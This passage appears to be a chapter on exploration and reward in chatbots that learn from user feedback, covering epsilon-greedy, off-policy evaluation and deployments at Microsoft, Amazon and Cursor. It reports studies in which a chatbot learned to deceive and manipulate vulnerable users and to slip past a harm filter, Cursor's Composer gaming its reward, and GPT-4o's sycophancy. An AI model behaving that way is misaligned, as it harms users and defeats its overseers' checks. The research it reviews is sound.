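Auer and colleagues tested their decaying ε-greedy schedule on seven simulated problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Three problems had two arms and four had ten. Each run lasted 100,000 choices, and the published curves show averages over 100 runs. With well-chosen settings, ε-greedy almost always did best.

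ε-greedy did clearly worse on two of the ten-arm problems. In the first, the best arm succeeded 90% of the time and the others 80%, 70% or 60%. Auer and colleagues explain that uniform exploration is wasteful when there are many worse arms, especially if they differ widely. In the second problem, the best arm succeeded 55% of the time and the other nine 45%. The explanation fits this case less well, because ε-greedy did fine on a problem with the same gaps, where the best arm succeeded 90% of the time and the other nine 80%. Rewards are noisier when success rates are close to 50%, so each arm needs more trials, which probably hurt ε-greedy.

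To get these well-chosen settings, Auer and colleagues set d to the true gap and searched for a good value of c separately for each problem. No single c worked reasonably well on all seven problems. Performance fell quickly when c was off, except in the 90%-against-80% problem with ten arms. The simulations therefore show what ε-greedy can achieve when its settings are chosen with hindsight, but the operator of a live service can't rerun the first 100,000 conversations with a better c.

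A variant of UCB1 called UCB1-Tuned did about as well in most cases without either piece of information. It replaces UCB1's bonus with

√( (ln t / N) × min{¼, V} ),

where N is the number of times the learner has chosen the arm and V is a cautious estimate of how much the arm's rewards vary. This bonus is never more than about 35% of UCB1's, so the learner explores much less. Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

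### Judging a new policy from an old log

A log of real conversations contains real reactions, and off-policy evaluation uses them to estimate how a different policy would have done. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2021), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, describe the standard method, inverse propensity scoring. Written for rewards, the estimate for a new policy π is

(1/n) × Σ r_t × 1{π(x_t) = a_t} / p_t,

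where n is the number of logged conversations. For conversation t, x_t is the context, a_t the reply the chatbot served, r_t the reward and p_t the propensity. The factor 1{…} equals 1 if the new policy would have served the same reply and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the four-reply chatbot has logged 100,000 conversations with ε at 0.1 and reply A in the lead, and the operator wants to know how it would have done if it had always used reply B.

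1. Keep the conversations that opened with B. There are about 2,500, because B had a propensity of 0.025.
2. Divide each reward by the propensity. A satisfied user counts as 1/0.025, or 40, and a dissatisfied one as 0.
3. Add up the results and divide by all 100,000 conversations. About 1,750 of the B users were satisfied, and 1,750 × 40 / 100,000 is 70%, which is B's true rate.

The method is right on average because every user had a 0.025 chance of receiving B and counts 40 times if they did, so their expected weight is 1. It also works for policies that depend on the user. To evaluate a chatbot that serves A to experienced customers and B to new ones, the operator would use only the records in which customers received the version that policy would serve them, counting each A record 1.08 times and each B record 40 times.

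The large weights make the estimate noisy. With 100,000 conversations, its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.14 points if all 100,000 users had received B. The log is about as informative as a live test of B on 760 users, even though 2,500 users received B. Much of the noise comes from chance variation in how many users receive B. If 2,550 users receive it instead of 2,500, the estimate rises by 1.4 points even if exactly 70% of them are satisfied.

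The doubly robust estimator removes much of this noise. It starts from a model's prediction of how each user would have reacted to B, and uses the B records only to correct the prediction's errors:

prediction + (r_t − prediction) / p_t,

with the second term included only if the chatbot served B. If the model predicts 70%, the standard error falls to 0.9 points. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but leaves it right on average, as long as the propensities are correct.

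Neither method works if the old system never explored. If the chatbot always used A, there are no B records, and the first formula returns a satisfaction rate of 0% for B, however good B is. If the operator had logged complaints instead, the formula would return a complaint rate of 0%, and B would look perfect. The doubly robust estimator would return the model's prediction, with no B records to correct it.

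Even a well-explored log shows only how users responded to an occasional B in a service that mostly used A. They may respond differently if every conversation opens with B. For a chatbot that chooses a new reply at every turn, the weights also multiply across turns. A five-turn conversation with an exploratory reply at each turn would count 40⁵ (about 102 million) times, so one such record could outweigh the rest of the log.

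### Hundreds of datasets replayed as bandits

Bietti and colleagues also ran the largest comparison of contextual bandit algorithms at the time. They used 524 existing datasets that gave the right answer for every item or the cost of every possible answer. Of these, 516 were ordinary classification problems, on data ranging from text to medical records and gene expression. Each algorithm received an item, chose a label, and learned only how good that label was. Because the datasets also contained the results of the other choices, the researchers could run every algorithm on the same items.

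The researchers concentrated on five algorithms. Two were ε-greedy with a fixed ε and the greedy rule. A third, RegCB, uses confidence bounds, like UCB1. The last two, Cover-NU and Bag-greedy, each train several policies and choose among the labels these recommend. The table compares the other four algorithms with ε-greedy on 322 datasets that the researchers had not used for tuning. Each figure is the number of datasets on which the algorithm did significantly better than ε-greedy, minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

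| Algorithm | Right = −1, wrong = 0 | Right = 0, wrong = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB | +69 | +117 |
| Cover-NU | +54 | +74 |
| Greedy | +53 | +51 |
| Bag-greedy | +18 | +15 |

ε-greedy came last in both columns. The greedy rule did surprisingly well, and Bietti and colleagues suggest that differences between the items gave it enough variety to learn from, as the greedy theorems would predict. Random tie-breaking and noise in the learning process may also have helped. The advantage over ε-greedy was especially clear on long runs. Among the 43 datasets with at least 10,000 items, the greedy rule's net lead was 34. This fits the linear regret of a constant ε.

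The two columns differ only in how the researchers encoded the losses, which in principle should not matter but changes a model's first guesses. An untrained linear model predicts 0 for everything. In the first column 0 means "wrong", a reasonable guess when most labels are wrong, and in the second it means "right". RegCB's net lead over the greedy rule was only 9 datasets with the first encoding but 62 with the second, where Cover-NU also overtook the greedy rule. When the researchers tuned every algorithm separately for each dataset, the greedy rule's lead over ε-greedy under the second encoding shrank to 6 datasets out of 521. Greedy has fewer settings to tune, so it had less to gain. The greedy rule did perform well, but its ranking depended on the loss encoding and the tuning.

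ε-greedy did much better on a different test. Bietti and colleagues used each algorithm's log to estimate how a policy that chose labels at random would have done. With K possible labels, such a policy is right with probability 1/K, so they could measure the error of every estimate. The logs from ε-greedy gave very accurate estimates on the larger datasets, whereas those from the other four were biased because they contained too few of the choices that looked bad. The random choices that put ε-greedy last in the main comparison also made its data the most reusable.

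Users in a replayed dataset can't react to the learner's choices. If the learner files an email about billing under "technical problem", the next email doesn't change, because no user gets annoyed, leaves or learns to rephrase. Each email also has a correct label to score against, whereas a live user may give a thumbs-up to a plausible wrong answer. Bietti and colleagues shuffled the items, which removed any drift over time, and they name stationary data as a key limitation. Their comparison therefore omits drift, the main reason for keeping ε constant.

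### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Researchers can study users' reactions without involving real people by having a language model play the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test whether a chatbot trained on ratings would learn to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues' examples had raised that possibility only in theory.

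The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and the model playing the users rated its replies. Training then made the highest-rated kinds of reply more likely and the lowest-rated less likely, and the next round began with the updated chatbot. There was no separate exploration rule, so the chatbot found new behaviour only through the randomness of text generation, which becomes a form of exploration once a system learns from the results.

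The conversations covered four situations, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all of them.

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for plans involving drugs, theft or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a flight or ticket booking failed, users gave bad ratings for hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
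- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only 2% of users were vulnerable, with a background that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and the rest gave good ratings for good advice. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully towards the vulnerable users and appropriately towards everyone else, even when the descriptions didn't say outright that the vulnerable users were gullible.

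Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from vulnerable users. Average ratings don't reveal it either, because they rise as the chatbot gets better at pleasing the vulnerable group. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference between the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users and the original model.

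Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. The first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot in the therapy conversations remained nearly as harmful. It scored better on the standard tests, however, so the safeguard mainly made the problem harder to detect. The second used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every case. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, a subtler behaviour that the filter often missed.

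When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, so reading the reasoning would not have been a dependable safeguard. Training also made Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

The experiment shows what training on ratings can do if some users reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many real users do, because the researchers decided which replies the simulated users would like. In the advice conversations, for example, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Training on up to ten steps was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm, so the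 experiment provides little evidence about slow changes in a person's preferences.

A contextual bandit that chooses among a chatbot's four fixed openings can't invent a lie about a booking. But if one opening encouraged risky plans, the bandit could learn in the same way to use it only with the users who rate it highly. Random exploration would provide the data by showing that opening to some vulnerable users, whether or not it had done well before.

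### Language models as the learner

A language model can also replace the bandit algorithm. The prompt describes the options and lists past choices and their rewards, and the model then chooses again. The model's parameters stay the same, so it learns only from the history in the prompt.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in this role. In their main test problem, the model chose among five buttons, one with a 60% chance of success and four with a 40% chance. The model made 100 choices in most experiments. The researchers also varied the prompt in several ways.

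Most combinations of model and prompt failed in a way that resembles the greedy rule. At some point the model stopped choosing the best button and never went back to it. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of runs of 500 choices. A few prompts caused the opposite problem. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button and used those probabilities to draw the choice, it kept using all five about equally often and hardly benefited from what it had learned.

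Only one combination explored well. It used GPT-4 with a hint that exploring was worthwhile, instructions to reason before answering, and a summary of each button's average reward instead of the full history. In 40 runs of 200 choices, it gave up on the best button in about one run (3%), compared with about five (12%) for the same prompt with the full history. This is at best suggestive evidence that the summary matters. The median run earned more with the full history, because a minority of failed runs has little effect on a median. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that such failures would dominate over a longer period.

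Later tests found similar problems in newer models. *TextBandit* (2025) tested small models without letting them reason first. Phi-2 chose the best option 25.4% of the time, the lowest rate, and Qwen3-4B chose it 89.2% of the time, the highest. The larger Qwen3-8B chose it only 37.5% of the time, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Some models picked an option at random and stuck with it even though another was better. *Failing to Explore* (2026) used other tasks, including a search for the highest point of a hidden landscape. Simple strategies that explored first and exploited later outperformed the language models on every task. In the landscape task, the models often settled on a nearby peak and spent most of their remaining attempts around it.

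Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) show in *Semantic Bandits* that options' names can matter more than their rewards. They gave three models a choice between three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main comparison, each option always gave the same reward, so one trial of each was enough to find the best. The options had either random names, such as "f4tjo5", or the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which could be accurate or reversed. The table gives the regret, as a share of the maximum possible, in a version where the model recommended clothes to a user.

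| Learner | Random names | Accurate names | Reversed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the options had random names, Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as UCB1. With reversed names, OLMo chose the worst option almost every time. Reversed names had little effect on Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the options had realistic names and the one that sounded best for the user gave the lowest reward. This last test is closer to a real risk for a recommendation service, because some people don't like what their description suggests they would like.

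The models were also much more likely to try another option after a negative reward than after a positive one, even when the differences between the options were the same. An operator who records helpful and unhelpful replies as 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 might get a different amount of exploration. A warning that the names could be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot. Both usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were accurate, so the operator would have to know in advance whether to trust the model's expectations.

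Austin and colleagues tested two mid-sized open models and a lightweight Gemini model, running each condition only ten times. Gemini's results suggest that stronger models may explore simple problems well, but they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would handle harder ones.

An alternative is to leave the exploring to a bandit algorithm and use the language model only to describe the situation. *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that choose software tools. Just before each choice, it passes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as context to LinUCB, which picks the tool. Only the bandit's estimates change afterwards. Yu and colleagues prefer LinUCB to ε-greedy because it explores the tools whose estimates are uncertain in the current context.

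One study compared a bandit method with one that keeps written notes on past attempts. Across two language models and four sets of tasks, the bandit did better in seven of the eight comparisons. But the researchers had a list of the right tools for each task, so the system received a correct verdict immediately after every choice, which is more reliable feedback than users of a support chatbot provide.

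### Learning from conversations that already happened

In old conversations, users often explain what was wrong with a reply, and a system can learn from these explanations without trying random alternatives on anyone. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) call their version of this Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They used WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. According to their automatic classification, 26.5% of user messages repeated an earlier request with some kind of feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

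Their first method uses the corrections. If a user responds to a reply by asking for figures, for example, a language model rewrites the reply to include them. Training then makes the chatbot prefer the rewritten reply to the original. The second method covers requests that received no feedback. A language model summarizes each user's preferences from their past conversations, the chatbot writes 64 candidate replies, and a separate scoring model picks the best and worst for that user. These two replies become the training pair.

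The second method achieved a win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well chatbots follow instructions, and beat all the alternatives that Jin and colleagues tried. Both methods improved personalization, and a study with human judges supported this result. The first method also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, although the users in those tests were simulated and only pointed out which step of a solution was wrong.

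Corrections help with the huge number of possible replies, a problem that ε-greedy can't solve. A thumbs-down shows only that one reply failed, while a correction such as "I need figures" points to a better reply that the chatbot may never have produced by chance. But the log doesn't show how the same user would have reacted to the rewrite. Jin and colleagues use the scoring model to estimate this, so the chatbot can learn from scoring errors. They also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from a Llama model, so some corrections may refer to faults that the new replies don't have.

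The summaries of users' preferences could also make manipulation easier to target. Williams and colleagues' chatbot manipulated some users and not others based on hints about their personalities, and a summary could provide such hints more directly. Jin and colleagues filter their training data for quality, but a scoring model that rewards whatever suits a particular user may also give flattery a high score when that user likes it.

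In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to logs from the online retailer JD.com. They first train the shopping assistant to rank the product that a customer eventually bought as high as possible. They then give a copy of the assistant the customer's next message, such as a complaint that a product is too expensive, and train the original to choose words as the copy would. This teaches the assistant to anticipate objections before customers raise them. They report better recommendations and more helpful replies than with other training methods.

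Customers are unlikely to buy products they never saw, so the purchase data favour whatever the old assistant and its search tool displayed. A better product that neither showed earns no reward, just as reply B earns none in a log where the chatbot always used A. In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues also discard messages in which customers change the subject or abandon the search, because these provide little information about how to improve the reply. Some of those customers may have left because of the assistant, in which case the training data omit the people it served worst.

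## Live systems that learn from their users

Unlike replayed logs and simulations, live systems have real users, who can get annoyed, ask for a human or leave. Several companies have published how much their systems explore, what they count as reward and what resulted, although they have little reason to publish their worst experiments. Few of these systems use ε-greedy. Most favour promising options when they explore, and their clearest failures came from rewards that didn't match what users needed.

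### ε-greedy on a news site

MSN, Microsoft's news site, explored about three times as much as the chatbot in the running example. It used the Decision Service to pick the most prominent article in a section of its homepage, and Agarwal and colleagues report an ε of 33%. Editors first narrowed the choice to a few dozen articles at most. With 20 articles, about 31% of visits would feature an article other than the one the learner ranked first. The learner received each visitor's location and, for logged-in visitors, some demographic details and the topics they had clicked on before. A click within ten minutes counted as the reward, and the system deployed a new model every five minutes. Editors could lock an article in place, for example during breaking news.

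MSN first ran an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a service. Over two weeks, the learner got over 25% more clicks than the editors' ordering in one section of the page. In another section, with ten times the traffic, it got 5.3% more. People visited at least as often and stayed at least as long as before. In early 2016, MSN made the learner the default for all logged-in users. The gains probably account for the clicks lost to exploration, since MSN tested the live system with its random articles included.

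A high, constant ε suits news recommendation. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on one day of data and left it unchanged, it earned 73% as many clicks on the second day as a model trained on that day's data, and 46% as many on the third. The system therefore has to collect fresh data on every article continuously. At 1,000 requests a second and with 20 articles, an ε of 33% shows each article at random about 5,000 times in five minutes. An ε of 1% would show each one about 150 times, too few to measure a click rate of a few percent. Random articles also do visitors little harm, because they can skip an uninteresting headline in a second and still use the rest of the page.

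Complex, a media company with far less traffic (about 35,000 events a day), also started with ε-greedy. Using only the log that ε-greedy had collected, Agarwal and colleagues found that Bag, which explores among the choices of several trained policies, would get more clicks.

Microsoft also sold ε-greedy to other companies as part of Personalizer, a cloud service for choosing what to show each user. The customer sets the percentage of requests that explore, which Microsoft calls "a business decision". The service decides whether to explore separately for each request, so one person can get the model's best choice now and a random one a minute later. Microsoft says that in Personalizer's apprentice mode, users always get the application's default choice while the model learns by observing. Users then get no random choices, but the model gets no data on how they react to anything except the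 default.

Personalizer was poorly suited to a decaying ε. According to Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop*, changing the exploration percentage resets the model and retrains it on no more than the last two days of data. An operator who lowered ε in steps would therefore lose the older data each time. Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer set-ups in September 2023, announced that it would retire the service on 1 October 2026, and recommends an open-source replacement.

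### Why a support chatbot dropped ε-greedy

Microsoft's customer support chatbot, the Virtual Agent, is the closest real counterpart to the four-reply example. When a customer describes a problem, it can start a solution, ask a yes/no question, offer two to four topics to choose from, or reply that it didn't understand. The main reward is the customer's answer when the chatbot asks whether it solved the problem. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) recommends that other developers avoid ε-greedy.

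They object that ε-greedy treats every option except the leader as equally plausible. Besides giving customers irrelevant answers, this makes the log less useful for evaluating new policies. Karampatziakis and colleagues measure the log's usefulness by its effective sample size,

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of record i under inverse propensity scoring. With 20 options and ε at 0.1, each option other than the leader has a propensity of 0.005, so one matching record can count as 200 conversations. For a new policy that agrees with the old one on half of all requests and acts randomly on the rest, they put the effective sample size at 1% of the log. A log of 100,000 conversations is then worth about 1,000.

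This seems to contradict Bietti and colleagues' finding that ε-greedy logs gave the most accurate estimates. The results probably differ because a log is most informative about policies that resemble the exploration that produced it. Bietti and colleagues used the logs to evaluate a policy that chose at random, for which uniform exploration is ideal. Microsoft's team wanted to evaluate plausible successors to a working chatbot, which would mostly choose among the top few candidates.

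The team's first replacement for ε-greedy was a crude scheme that ranked the candidates by a rough score, kept the existing rules' choice at the top, and gave each rank a fixed weight. With weights of 90, 8 and 2, for example, the second-ranked of three candidates would get 8% of the requests. Even this scheme produced much more reliable estimates than ε-greedy.

Karampatziakis and colleagues also excluded some decisions from exploration. For example, the chatbot has to comply when a customer asks for a human. Customers also expected the same question to return the same list, for instance so that they could try the second suggestion after the first had failed. The chatbot therefore computed its random draw from the customer's identifier and the text of the question, which made the result repeatable. At one point the identifier went blank for a large share of traffic, and the offline estimates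 stopped matching the live results. Presumably everyone in that group who asked the same question was getting the same random draw.

With such limits in place, Karampatziakis and colleagues found that the effect of exploration on business metrics was indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuation. This is reassuring about the average, but a metric that fluctuates by half a percent could hide a bad experience for one customer in 200.

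By 2021, the chatbot explored in proportion to its uncertainty. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes two parts of it. The first uses Thompson sampling to suggest up to six help topics when someone clicks "Get help" in the Windows settings, before they type anything.

1. For each topic, count the successes S and failures F over a recent period.
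2. Draw a random score from the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution. The scores centre roughly on the topic's success rate, and vary widely if the topic has had few trials.
3. Rank the topics by their scores.

A topic with two successes in three trials will often come first by luck, but one with 200 successes in 1,000 trials will almost never outrank one with 500 in 1,000. As an extra safeguard, the chatbot compares the total score of its new list with that of the human editors' list and shows the higher-scoring one.

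The other part handles typed questions. It chooses an option with a probability proportional to

exp(−2 × b × g²),

where g is the predicted gap to the best option and b measures how much data the model has on similar choices. With b at 20, an option with a gap of 0.1 still gets two-thirds of the leader's probability, while one with a gap of 0.6 gets less than a millionth. ε-greedy would explore both equally often. The formula also gives each choice a known propensity, which Thompson sampling doesn't directly provide.

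In an A/B test, this version's problem resolution rate was 12.45% higher, in relative terms, than the previous learned policy's. The rate covers only customers who answered the survey, and most don't. The two versions also used different learning methods, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the exploration rule alone. Compared with the chatbot's original hand-written rules, the new version solved more problems but sent more customers to human staff. Sajeev and colleagues suggest that it more often detected when none of its answers fitted.

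### Exploring within a single conversation

Tang and Shang (2025) used literal ε-greedy at a much higher rate in AURA, a chatbot they developed at the University of Missouri for surveys about campus life. After each answer, AURA chooses among five types of follow-up: asking for a specific example, asking for more detail, moving to a related topic, acknowledging what the person said ("validation"), or inviting them to continue. A language model then words the follow-up. With ε at 0.30 and up to 15 exchanges, AURA makes about four random choices per conversation.

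The reward is the change in a quality score from one answer to the next:

Q = 0.20 × length + 0.20 × self-disclosure + 0.35 × emotion + 0.25 × specificity.

Each part runs from 0 to 1, with length reaching 1 at 29 words and self-disclosure at three first-person pronouns. AURA starts each conversation with estimates from 96 earlier conversations with real people, updates them with a step size of 0.3, and discards the updates at the end. Random questions therefore can't help later respondents, as they can in the systems that pool their data. Any benefit must come within the same conversation, and even then the university gains more from the better answers than the respondent does.

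The tests of AURA used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, in place of people. It played students with four different profiles in 80 conversations, 20 for each version of the system. The baseline picked question types at random in the same proportions as an older chatbot, which had mostly asked for specific examples. The gain in the table is the change in quality between the first and last answers.

| Version | Mean gain | Standard deviation | p-value against baseline | Share of validation |
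|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.006 | 0.118 | – | 0.8% |
| ε = 0.15 | +0.087 | 0.190 | 0.078 | 2.9% |
| ε = 0.30 | +0.070 | 0.106 | 0.044 | 7.9% |
| ε falling from 0.40 to 0.05 | +0.034 | 0.135 | 0.345 | 3.8% |

Tang and Shang recommend 0.30 because only that version differed significantly from the baseline. But the mean gain was larger at 0.15, and it was not significant because the results at 0.15 varied more. They also made three comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. The usual correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.017, and none of the versions would meet it.

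Random draws alone would explain most of the roughly tenfold rise in validation that the researchers interpret as something the system learned. With five question types, random draws produce each type 6% of the time at an ε of 0.30, 3% at an ε of 0.15, and 4.3% under the falling schedule, all close to the observed shares. The experiment also had no version with ε at zero, so a greedy chatbot that started from the same estimates and asked no random questions might have done just as well.

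The reward would need attention before AURA surveyed real people about topics such as discrimination or screened them for mental health problems, an application Tang and Shang suggest. Emotion has the largest weight, and its score measures how strong a feeling is, regardless of whether it is good or bad. A question that upsets someone can therefore receive a higher reward than one that calms them. Tang and Shang acknowledge that they didn't measure trust or comfort.

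### Limits on change in Alexa

A test on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa shows how little of a learning system's effect may come from random exploration. Alexa has to choose which of its thousands of "skills", or apps, should respond to each customer request. In *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022) tested a learner that makes this choice with about 6 million customers. Its reward was an estimate of user satisfaction that combined direct feedback, indirect signs and the output of other models. They deployed four successive versions over four weeks.

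The learner didn't use ε-greedy. It turned its scores into probabilities and drew from them, so it rarely chose anything except its favourite when it was confident. To limit abrupt changes, Kachuee and colleagues combined two models. One tried to maximize satisfaction, while the other copied the existing system. For each type of request, such as playing music, the combination had to make the same choice as the existing system at least 90% of the time. If the satisfaction model agreed with the existing system in a share κ of cases and κ was below 0.9, the copy handled a share of the requests equal to

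(0.9 − κ) / (1 − κ).

With κ at 0.8, for example, the copy would handle half of the requests. The existing choice would then apply to all of that half and 80% of the other half, or 90% of requests overall.

Before each deployment, Kachuee and colleagues estimated from logged data how the new version would behave.

| Weekly version | Predicted reward | Same choice as the existing system | Random exploration |
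|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.37% | 98.06% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 93.41% | 98.01% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 93.88% | 97.75% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 97.71% | 0.13% |

About 2% of requests got a different choice than before, which is 7 to 18 times the rate of random exploration. Most customers who noticed a change were therefore seeing the result of learning rather than random exploration. In the live test, the reward generally improved over the four weeks, but the fourth version did worse than the third. The offline estimate had predicted this decline, but Amazon deployed the version because the decline was within its tolerance.

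If every random choice in the fourth version had failed where the favourite would have succeeded, exploration would have made 0.13% of requests fail. The predicted decline of 0.13 percentage points is as large as this worst case. A limit on ε would not have prevented an acceptable-looking update from having the same effect.

A single limit also doesn't account for mistakes mattering more for some requests than for others. In *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee and Lee (2022) let the operator set, for each kind of request, a range for how often the new model must make the same choice as the current one. In one of their configurations, the range was at least 99% for shopping, home automation and notifications, 90–97% for music, 80–95% for knowledge questions and at least 98% for everything else. Training penalized the model for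 falling outside these ranges. They tested the method on about 40 million logged requests, so no customer experienced these limits.

The upper limits are unusual because they force the model to change something. If the current system already handled 97% of knowledge questions in the best way, a 95% ceiling would make some answers worse. Under all of the ranges, a changed answer that wastes ten seconds counts the same as one that misleads somebody about a medicine.

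### When the reward is wrong

Exploration harms users who are given a worse option so that the system can learn, while a misleading reward harms users who get the greedy choice, because the system has learned to prefer the wrong option. In the earlier example of misleading ratings, a chatbot that maximized the share of positive ratings would settle on reply C, although reply A satisfies more users. With ε at 0.1, 97.5% of users would get a reply other than A, and 97,500 fewer users per million would be satisfied than if everyone got A, compared with 7,500 fewer under a correct reward. Setting ε to zero under the misleading reward would raise the loss to 100,000, because users would get reply A only through random draws.

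Microsoft's support chatbot had a milder version of this problem. The first learner for the Windows help topics ranked topics by the probability of a click times the probability that a user who clicked would report the problem solved. In an A/B test, it increased both chatbot use and "self-help success" compared with the editors' lists. This measure counts a conversation as a success if the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for a human or say the answer was useless, so it includes customers who quietly give up. Microsoft deployed the learner to everyone except a small group, which kept the editors' lists.

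As the learner kept updating, a smaller share of its customers said their problem was solved than with the editors' lists, though it still did better on the other two measures. Sajeev and colleagues then gave clicks less weight wherever they had enough survey answers. After several weeks, the new version's problem resolution rate was 2.36% higher than with the editors' lists, and 4.09% fewer conversations ended with a human agent. The improvement suggests that clicks had been given too much weight, although other things may also have changed between the two tests. The decline would have been hard to notice without the small group that kept the editors' lists, because the first A/B test had already ended with good results.

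### Coding tools that retrain within hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its models on users' reactions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of a model's actions according to the rewards they earn. If π_θ(a|s) is the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action a in situation s, and r is the reward, then the direction in which average reward grows fastest is

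E[ r × ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) ].

The model acts, users react, and training makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized ones less likely. As in Williams and colleagues' experiment, exploration comes only from the model's randomness, so the model hardly ever tries actions with very low probability.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simplified version, which gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore earns more by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

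The formula is valid only if the actions come from the model being trained. Cursor therefore has to deploy each new version to users to collect fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit is mainly fewer interruptions. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the code later works.

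Cursor then applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that a new version can go live as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for serious deterioration. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these small differences are.

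Cursor describes two ways the reward went wrong. In one, the problem involved Composer's calls to other tools, which it often needs for tasks such as reading a file. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Genuine attempts at hard tasks often earned a penalty, which made them less probable. Broken calls never earned one, so some of the lost probability shifted to them. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as failures.

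The other, subtler problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing any, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking more and more of them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

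Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with among real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but they say people with work to do are less forgiving, so each attempt helps reveal a flaw in the system. Their two examples support this only weakly. Programmers presumably disliked the needless questions, but the reward didn't measure their annoyance, and the company found the problem only through its monitoring. With the broken tool calls, the training system was discarding the records that would have shown the failure. Users' dissatisfaction helps only if it reaches the developers through some measure that the reward hasn't already distorted.

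Jackson and colleagues add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is correct, but in both examples it didn't. Programming also favours their argument, because bad code tends to fail eventually, and the user then notices. Bad advice that agrees with what someone already believes can go unnoticed for much longer.

### Thumbs-up data and flattery in ChatGPT

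On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

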